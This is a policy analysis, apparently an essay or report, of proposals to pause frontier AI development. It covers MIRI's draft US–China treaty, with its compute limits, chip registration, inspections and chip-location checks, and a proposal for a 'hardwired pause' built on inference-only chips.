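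Critics worry that a government able to slow AI will do so too readily. The AI Daily Brief lists complaints about the letter, including naivety about China and regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. *Radical Optionality* argues for preparation on the grounds that if AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, almost anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly is worth doing. A sceptic could reasonably ask which measures this argument would rule out.

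Several signers share some of this concern. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown put control of AI in a few hands, and that a mechanism invented in a crisis would surely be bad. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called pacing potentially extreme and said that deciding to use the tools would require rigorous evidence and broad international agreement. She is right to distinguish building the tools from using them, but nothing in the letter would stop a future government from using them without that evidence or agreement.

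The government has already intervened without such tools. Nolan reports that in the two months before the letter, it restricted frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls.

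## A treaty to halt more capable AI by counting chips

Unlike IFP's plan, a draft treaty from Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offers China chips in return for restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The paper appeared in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), and the longer preprint includes the draft treaty's fifteen articles.

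Scher and colleagues don't think one country can usefully stop alone. They estimate that if the US paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint pause that didn't bind other countries might gain a couple of years. They list losing the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, whereas Amodei and IFP both want to keep that lead.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the US and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would count chips, run inspections and update the limits, and either government could veto its decisions. Other countries would join later. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not sign, so it would accept inspections through a side arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

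### What the treaty would forbid

Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the treaty sets limits on training and treats any unauthorised development above those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
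| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report their code and data first, and American and Chinese inspectors on site approve the run in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The main limit on training compute is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's order. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set it this low because no one can predict a model's capabilities before training it, and because better algorithms will let a training run of that size produce more capable models every year.

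The treaty would let people keep using existing models, so American companies would keep their better models and Chinese companies could not train new ones to match them. This seems to preserve much of the American lead, and China may well object to that.

Article VIII also restricts research on training methods that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training over many sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Governments would monitor some of this work and ban the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. The ban would apply to human researchers too, whereas Amodei's speed limit applies only to AI that helps build its successor.

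### Counting and watching the chips

The treaty applies to any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that much hardware. Checking compliance would take five steps:

1. Within 120 days, each country registers all such clusters, giving the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips. Inspectors can compare the register with chip and server companies' sales records.
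2. Each country gathers these clusters into declared sites. Large data centres can stay where they are, under the same owners. Small clusters move into larger buildings, and their owners use them over the internet.
3. Inspectors watch what the chips do, using cameras, power meters and reruns of declared work. They can also restrict the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than inference. If they can't tell what a site is doing, its operator must switch the chips off.
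4. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Owners give 14 days' notice before moving any chip, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.
5. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared chips, using satellite images, electricity data and interviews with technicians. Whistleblowers can get asylum. Either government can request a short-notice "challenge inspection", and once the council approves it, the host country has 24 hours to open the site.

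The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic even on the draft's own timetable. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect clusters of more than 10,000 H100s to be found on the first day and clusters of more than 100 within 100 days, but they allow two years to find the rest.

The third step is technically the least developed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. Until researchers make substantial progress, a cheating country could probably get around all three. The other three are whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work, which rely on people and are much closer to ready. How well they work depends on how many people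 know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

Baker and colleagues studied cases where thousands of chips are used for several months, so their fairly hopeful conclusion doesn't show that inspectors could monitor clusters of just over 16 chips.

### Checking where a chip is

In a location check, a server in a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key so that another chip can't answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres apart, would take at least about 45 milliseconds. The chip's owner can make it appear farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it appear closer.

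Measurements from several servers narrow down a chip's location but are not sufficient on their own, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). Nvidia has built software that times messages between a chip and Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Customers install the software themselves, and it works first on Blackwell chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia was still looking into support for older generations, such as the H100. Reuters reported that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips.

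In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for checks the US could introduce within about a year. They suggest that the same methods could later be used to monitor an international agreement. The first five rows of the table draw on their assessment, and the last three draw on one by Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it checks | How ready it is | Main weakness |
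|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Location | Fairly established | Sellers can forge documents |
| Visits to data centres | Location | Established | Expensive, and hosts can stage them |
| Live video tours | Location | Fairly established | Hosts can fake the video |
| Asking owners to send back randomly chosen chips | Location | New | Disrupts the owner's work |
| Timing a chip's replies | Location | New, but possible within about a year | Can't see chips in transit or storage |
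| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Location and use | Mostly ready | Accomplices may stay silent |
| Sensors and data taps outside the chip | Use | Needs research | Cheats can get around early versions |
| Security features inside the chip | Use | Needs research | Some existing chips may need replacing |

The Super Micro smuggling case shows why visits alone aren't enough. Prosecutors allege that after sending servers to China, the smugglers set up non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one of the accused posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors therefore need to read the labels and also check that the machines work.

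The methods that could be ready soonest mostly show where a chip is. That is most of what export enforcement needs, but a treaty also requires knowing what the chip is doing. CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for location checks, stresses that the checks reveal only a chip's approximate region and nothing about the models it trains. This limit helps reassure customers, but it also means that the Chip Security Act, for example, would provide only part of the system a treaty needs.

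### What would happen to chip controls

Article VI would largely end chip controls between the United States and China and replace them with a shared system. It would also apply strict controls to countries outside the treaty.

| | AI chips | Chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Between members | "Presumption of approval", with tracking | Needs "consensus of the Executive Council" |
| To non-members | "Presumption of denial" | "Presumption of denial" |

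Under the treaty, China could buy the best American chips as long as it put them in declared sites and let inspectors monitor them. This is a much better offer to China than any in Amodei's or IFP's plans. It is also less risky for the US than selling the same chips today, because the treaty would let China use them to run existing models but not to train better ones.

The US would keep its veto on sending chipmaking machines to China. Scher and colleagues treat machines more strictly than chips because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for a country that has left the treaty. But the rule applies to sales within member countries as well as between them, so China would also get a veto on new machines for factories in the United States. American officials who want a larger lead would find that very hard to accept.

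Countries outside the treaty would face wider restrictions than China does now. Members would need permission to sell them even ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre or newer technology. Non-members could still rent AI chips in member countries while inspectors watched, though Scher and colleagues suggest members could ban this too if necessary. Access to chips would give other countries a reason to join.

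The draft cites a precedent in CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War. Under the treaty, however, China would help decide whom to restrict. Baker and colleagues make a similar but more modest suggestion, that checking how buyers use exported chips could replace some bans on whole countries. American companies could then sell more without giving up the controls' security aims.

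### Training on hidden chips

Suppose a country hides 1,000 H100s and trains a model on them. Using 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, and running at half its maximum speed, each chip performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Reaching the treaty's limit would take

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.01 million seconds, or about 12 days.

Scher and colleagues make this calculation for several numbers of chips. The last column extends it to 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in Biden's order.

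| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

A secret training run that stopped at the limit would gain very little, because it would use less compute than DeepSeek-V3 did. A cheater would want to go far beyond the limit, which takes many chips or a lot of time. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000.

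That leaves a worrying range between the two. If the Chinese government secretly connected 1% of the chips in Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate, or 6,600 H100s, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months. They would draw about as much electricity as 6,600 American homes, which might not stand out on an industrial estate.

A country could also split its chips into groups too small to require registration. A hundred groups of 16 chips would reach the limit in about a week if they could train together without losing speed. Slow connections between sites make that difficult now, and the ban on research into training across many sites is meant to keep it so.

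### Do today's controls help a later treaty?

Scher and colleagues recommend keeping advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries and starting to track chips now, and warn that more hardware spreads around the world with every year of delay. This fits well with export controls, particularly those on chipmaking equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips and that tracking chips from the factory looks more effective than searching for undeclared data centres. It also says that tracking key chipmaking machines could probably prevent secret chip production for years. Inspectors have fewer factories to watch when fewer countries have those machines.

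The argument is weaker for bans on selling finished chips, because these bans encourage smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald note that diverted chips are hard to track or recover. For a treaty, the number of hidden chips matters more than the total. If a ban kept a million registered chips out of China but led smugglers to bring in 10,000 unregistered ones, it would greatly reduce China's compute and still make a treaty harder to enforce. China can also hide chips it bought legally, but inspectors would know that those chips existed and could ask to see them.

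Inspectors could monitor Chinese chip factories once the treaty began, since modern factories are hard to hide, but they would still depend on Chinese records to count chips made before then.

Controls on chipmaking equipment probably help a later treaty, but bans on finished chips help only if the government also stops smuggling. Selling China some chips with built-in location checks might prepare for a treaty better than a ban that smugglers evade. But it would also give China more compute in the meantime, which Amodei and IFP want to prevent.

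China could also become less willing to accept location checks in a treaty if the US uses them to enforce export controls. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain backdoors that the US could use, The Decoder reports. Nvidia denies that they do. A system that both countries had designed and tested would be easier for China to accept than one built to catch people smuggling chips to China.

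### Trust and enforcement

Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so the US and China would each verify compliance through their own intelligence agencies rather than rely on the Technical Body's word. The Technical Body would have to give both countries all of its information unfiltered. Cold War treaties offer precedents. One from 1987, on nuclear missiles, let inspectors watch former missile factories for 13 years and X-ray some of the vehicles that left.

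The draft still has a serious weakness, because China and the United States could each block a challenge inspection of their own territory. Such an inspection "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council", and both countries sit on the council. Decisions that a country has broken the treaty also need consensus. Baker and colleagues point out that other governments can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating, so a veto would raise suspicion, but it wouldn't give the other government proof.

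Inspections also risk exposing secrets, because inspectors would work close to models worth billions of dollars and some military data centres would fall under the rules. The draft bars inspectors from taking data out and allows more automated checks at sensitive sites, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that secrets may still leak.

If sanctions and diplomacy fail, Article XII allows a member to sabotage or bomb a site where there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence. The attacker doesn't need the council's approval first, but the council reviews the attack afterwards. Other members would agree not to treat a limited attack as a provocation. China and the US seem very unlikely to react so calmly to an attack on their own territory. The draft cites the attacks on nuclear facilities in Iran and the bombing of Iraq, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate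 with.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments would do these things anyway if they were frightened enough, and that clear rules make both cheating and overreaction less likely. Abecassis describes the agreement as a defensive coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. That reply works if both governments believe superintelligence would kill everyone, but if only one believes it, Article XII could start a war.

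The treaty would also be difficult to leave. A country would first have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. They mention stronger options left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the US and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

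Neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty now, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that political will often appears suddenly, for instance after a near miss, and suggests working towards a treaty in stages. The two countries would first track their own chips and promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Then they would set up secure channels and tell each other about large training runs before negotiating any limits. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing resembles part of the second stage, but neither government has offered to declare its chips.

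### Fewer chips each year

The treaty counts chips because training a dangerous model takes many of them, but that number is falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip threshold to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three to keep the same protection. After four years, they would have to monitor ordinary gaming computers. If the compute needed falls at least tenfold a year, as IFP estimates, they would have to do so after about two years.

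The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, because compute needs stop falling if nobody discovers better methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could keep track of many of them through interviews and employment records. But a small secret team with ordinary computers might escape notice, and one breakthrough could matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of normal progress. The Technical Body could lower the limits within hours in an emergency, but its inspectors would still need to find the extra chips that the lower limits covered.

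The plan also assumes that models already in use can't do much AI research. That seemed reasonable in August 2025, when the draft described existing models as not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Since then, METR's researchers have attributed much of Anthropic's faster progress to AI itself. Existing models could still search for better algorithms if new training were prevented. Inspectors would have to distinguish that work from ordinary inference, and Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that harmless uses of AI are hard to tell from dangerous ones.

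A country with no secret chips could still quit the treaty and use its declared ones. With 100,000 H100s, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days, far less time than other governments would need to agree on sanctions. Scher and colleagues considered removing existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because it would deprive people of the benefits of running today's models, and because they are optimistic that inspections and the threat of force would be enough.

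## A proposal to stop making chips that can train new models

A country that quit MIRI's treaty could immediately start training on its declared chips. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Once the old chips were gone, a country that quit would have to build new training hardware before it could start training.

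Coauthors William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, told the science magazine Nautilus that the pause might last ten years. Their plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause but don't trust each other. Holliday thinks the US could pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining, but the full ten years would need both countries.

### Replacing the chips

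The plan has four parts, which would overlap:

1. Factories stop making training-capable chips, the kind Nvidia sells now.
2. Governments find and register the training-capable chips that already exist, and check that nobody trains frontier models on them.
3. Factories start making inference-only chips, possibly ones that run only models that have passed safety standards.
4. Owners retire the old chips as the new ones become plentiful.

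*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that inference-only chips were one to four years away, so the old chips would do most of the computing at first.

Shrinking the stock of training chips matters because an ordinary pause gets more fragile with time. In Gan's model, compute keeps growing while both countries comply, so the later a country starts cheating, the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier. Under a hardwired pause, the compute available for training would fall instead.

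Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. At the prices Allen gave, 100,000 chips cost $2.5 billion to $6 billion. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper article about the plan, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say that going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Throughout that time, anyone cheating would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else, such as answering customers' questions.

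A government could stop training much sooner by ordering companies to use all their compute for inference, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests as a stopgap. But a government could cancel that order overnight, whereas rebuilding a stock of training chips would take years.

### What makes a chip bad at training

When a model writes text, the chip multiplies numbers by the model's weights to produce one token (a word or part of a word), then repeats this for the next token without changing the weights. In training, the chip also works backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error, then changes the weights. With a common method, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, compared with one or two bytes for running the finished model. The chips also have to share their results before each new step, so tens of thousands of them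 must work as one system, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains.

An inference-only chip would run trained models but restrict the operations needed to train new ones. Designers could also give it slower connections to other chips or less arithmetic capacity. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) found that generating text needs a lot of memory but little arithmetic. A GPU, the general-purpose chip that most developers use, uses less than 10% of its arithmetic capacity when generating text. A chip with a tenth of that capacity and the same memory could in principle generate text as quickly, but a training run would need ten times as many chips. The chip would also be slower at reading long prompts, which takes more arithmetic.

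The most specialized chips are built to run a single model. The Canadian start-up Taalas makes one called the HC1, which permanently stores a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, in its circuits. A single transistor holds part of a weight and does the multiplication, so the chip doesn't have to fetch weights from separate memory. Taalas claims the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as fast as an H200, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Independent testers had not confirmed this.

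The HC1 has 8 billion weights on a chip close to the largest size factories can print. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 such chips working together, which is a much harder engineering problem.

| Chip | What the factory fixes | Can people train on it? | Can it run a new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Chip optimised for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia | Little, but the design favours inference | Sometimes | Yes |
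| Fixed-architecture chip, such as Exstill | The model's structure | Not in practice | Yes, if it has the same structure |
| Model-specific chip, such as the HC1 | The structure and the weights | No | No, apart from small additions |

*Exstill* (2026) describes the compromise in the third row, in which the owner can load new weights without buying a new chip.

Model-specific chips sell poorly when a better model appears every few months. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that a pause would remove that problem, because the approved models would stay current for years. But people can't repair a model built into the hardware. If someone found in the second year of a pause that an approved model would help design a biological weapon, its owners might have to scrap every chip that carried it. The HC1 has some rewritable memory for small additions to the model, which might be enough for minor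 fixes.

### Who controls the supply chain

The proposal by Eichengreen and colleagues relies on a few products that almost nobody can replace. Shipping an EUV machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be difficult to deliver one secretly.

| Product | Use | Main controlling country |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's EUV machines | Printing the finest circuits | Netherlands |
| Zeiss's mirrors | Focusing light inside those machines | Germany |
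| Refined rare earths | Magnets and other parts of chipmaking equipment | China |
| High-purity quartz | Containers for melting silicon | United States |

Of these, China controls only rare earths, but the truce over them showed how important they are. Beijing could withhold them if American companies resumed making training chips, and Washington and its allies could withhold machines and parts if China resumed making them. Neither country could run the scheme alone, because Washington can't close China's existing factories and Beijing has no authority over Nvidia or TSMC.

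The balance is uneven, though. Withholding EUV machines mainly hurts a country's most advanced chipmaking, whereas withholding rare earths hurts carmakers and many others who have nothing to do with AI. China would probably find it harder to use such a broad threat over a suspected violation. It also has less to lose if EUV machines are withheld, because it is already cut off from them.

Even if sales of new chipmaking machines were controlled, TSMC could keep making training chips for years with the machines it already has, so Taiwan would be at least as important as the Netherlands in the early years. The same factories also make chips for phones, so closing them would be extremely costly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests letting inspectors check that the factories make only authorised designs. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*,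 from If Anyone Builds It, considers this feasible because AI chips differ noticeably from other advanced chips.

### Could the US sell inference-only chips to China?

Export controls use several of the same chokepoints, but only against China. A hardwired pause would also stop American companies from training frontier models, which addresses part of Xiang's complaint about being asked to slow down while the US pulls ahead. The US would still start the pause with better models and far more chips to run them on.

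During a pause, selling inference-only chips to China would be a fairly safe way to share the benefits of AI. That does not necessarily mean the US could sell them now and withhold only training chips, although the Cairo Review essay made a similar proposal to ease controls on inference hardware.

A chip that is merely worse at training isn't good enough. Amodei called the H20 unsuitable for training, but *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) found that Chinese companies had used better software to train leading models on chips that included H20s. Developers have also trained models on Amazon's Inferentia chips.

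Chips that can run models but not train them would still help China train models today, because they would free other GPUs for training. Suppose a Chinese company has 100,000 GPUs and uses half to serve customers and half for training. If it buys inference-only chips to serve its customers, it can move the 50,000 GPUs that were serving them to training and double its training compute. If all Chinese developers did this, and the worked example from IFP's figures also applies to training compute alone, the US lead would shrink by up to 3.25 months. The sale is safe only if someone also retires or monitors the freed GPUs, and today's export rules don't require that.

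*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes model-specific chips as making a model inseparable from its hardware, so Anthropic or OpenAI could sell a model in China without giving buyers a file they could copy. But buyers could still collect the model's answers, at up to 17,000 tokens a second if Taalas's figure is right, and use them for distillation.

The 2022 rules also justified the controls by citing autonomous weapons, faster military decisions and human rights abuses, all of which depend heavily on running models. Pausing training does nothing about these threats, and selling large numbers of inference-only chips could make them worse.

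How much worse depends on the chip. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, a Finnish article about Taalas, argues that a model fixed in hardware is a poor fit for the battlefield because it recognises old targets but not new ones. It says such chips are best for well-defined tasks that rarely change. Transcribing phone calls and matching faces are such tasks, so Chinese police might gain more than the army. An agreement could keep surveillance models off the approved list, but China is unlikely to let the US veto its police software.

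Supporters of chip controls would split over selling inference-only chips to China. Those who want the controls mainly to protect the US lead in developing new models would have little reason to oppose the sales during a verified pause, but Feith's objection to arming an adversary would still apply.

### Training that consists mostly of inference

In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at problems are inference. If these attempts take 80% of the computation in a training run, a developer that could run them on inference-only chips would need only a fifth as many training chips. A developer cheating with 20,000 hidden GPUs could then do a training run that would otherwise need 100,000.

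This works only if the inference chips can load the improved model after each round. The HC1 can't, because its weights never change, so it could supply attempts only from the original model. A fixed-architecture chip could load new weights after every round. That flexibility makes it a much greater risk, although owners would prefer it. Even the HC1's small additions could be a loophole, since a developer could train one elsewhere and load it.

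Limiting the chips to approved models would close most of this gap, because a half-trained model wouldn't be on the approved list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that today's proprietary software and hardware make it difficult for a chip to prove which model it is running. It also says it would probably not be easy to show that an approved model can't do restricted research.

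Holliday says that recursive self-improvement through training new models would not be feasible on inference-only chips. That seems right, but models running on these chips could still look for better training methods for people to use later. They might also become more capable without training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how developers improve results by letting a model reason for longer before it answers, which weakens rules based on the size of a training run. Cheap, fast inference chips would lower the cost of long reasoning.

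The plan works best if governments adopt it before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous model. After that, they would also have to monitor inference, even on small clusters, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Mythos, which Anthropic held back for months, is already a difficult case.

### Old chips and Chinese factories

Fithian is optimistic about finding existing chips because buying them creates extensive records. A business that spends $10 million on computers will report the purchase to the tax authorities to claim a large deduction. This argument is persuasive for American companies, but smugglers, who may have supplied a third of China's compute, have strong reasons to avoid leaving such records.

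He also points out that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI, but Astra didn't need all of OpenAI's hardware. A similar run would need only about 15% of the compute that China had at the end of 2025, even if each of Astra's 100,000 chips was worth three H100s.

Until the old chips are gone, inspectors have to check that they aren't training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three checks, any one of which might be enough to slow training substantially:

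- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of a chip's computation
- wiping the memory every few minutes, so that partly trained weights don't survive
- recomputing the outputs to make sure that less than 0.01% of the outgoing data could carry hidden messages

At the time of writing, its author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. Fithian accepts that the tools need more work, but thinks the scale of a frontier training run makes up for their weaknesses. Splitting the run between many small sites wouldn't easily hide it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* estimates that a cheat would need tens of thousands of sites, and any technician who visited one could report it.

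China's factories are a bigger problem in the long run. According to Fithian, China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. Even so, Huawei's planned 2026 output of 910C chips would equal about 450,000 H100s in raw processing power, enough for a run the size of Astra's, again assuming three H100s per chip. The pause therefore depends on Chinese factories also switching to inference-only chips, and on inspectors being able to confirm that they have.

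Model-specific chips might make that switch easier for China to accept. TSMC makes the HC1 with a 6-nanometre process, which is older than those used for the best GPUs, and the chip doesn't need the high-bandwidth memory that the US has restricted since 2024. SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips. If it could make something like the HC1, China could run its models more cheaply without American hardware. That would also weaken today's export controls on inference, with or without a pause.

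### Who would pay for it

Nvidia would lose its main product. In September, Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, argued against slowing down and urged the industry to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). AI companies have also signed long contracts for computing power. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion over the next decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel. Some of that money would pay for hardware that the pause is meant to retire.

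The industry might be divided, however. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that companies with approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stop them. Anthropic or OpenAI could profit greatly from ten years of much cheaper inference and no new competitors. A company a few months behind would be shut out, as would most Chinese companies if the approved models were mainly American.

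Public opinion could help this proposal. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) argues that voters who oppose data centres really want a pause on AI itself, and that targeting chips is the way to get one. He runs an organisation that campaigns on AI, so his reading of the election isn't neutral.

### Ten years of better algorithms

Eichengreen and colleagues say that the length of the pause depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. At recent rates, ten years looks far too long. The table starts from 100,000 chips and shows how many a five-month training run would need to match Astra as efficiency improves. The middle column uses the rate Scher and colleagues cite, at which the compute required falls by two-thirds each year, and the last column uses IFP's tenfold fall.

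| Years into the pause | Compute needed falls by two-thirds a year | Compute needed falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 10 |
| 6 | 140 | Less than 1 |
| 10 | 2 | Less than 1 |

On the slower estimate, a training run that matched Astra would need fewer than 10,000 chips after just over two years, and fewer than 1,000 after just over four. Intelligence services could probably detect a run that used 10,000. A cheat would want to surpass Astra, so it would have to wait somewhat longer before it could use so few chips. The 10,000-chip threshold would give a full decade of protection only if the compute needed fell by no more than about 21% a year.

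Progress would slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that such research takes relatively few chips, so a small secret group could continue it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, whatever governments do about frontier training.

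Governments could add the research limits in MIRI's treaty to the hardwired pause. As proposed, the pause allows more research than the treaty. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest internationally run "scientific preserves" where scientists could use training chips openly, so work in medicine or physics could continue. But if scientists in a preserve published a way to train models with much less computing power, they would shorten the pause for everyone, so the preserves would need rules about publication as well as chips.
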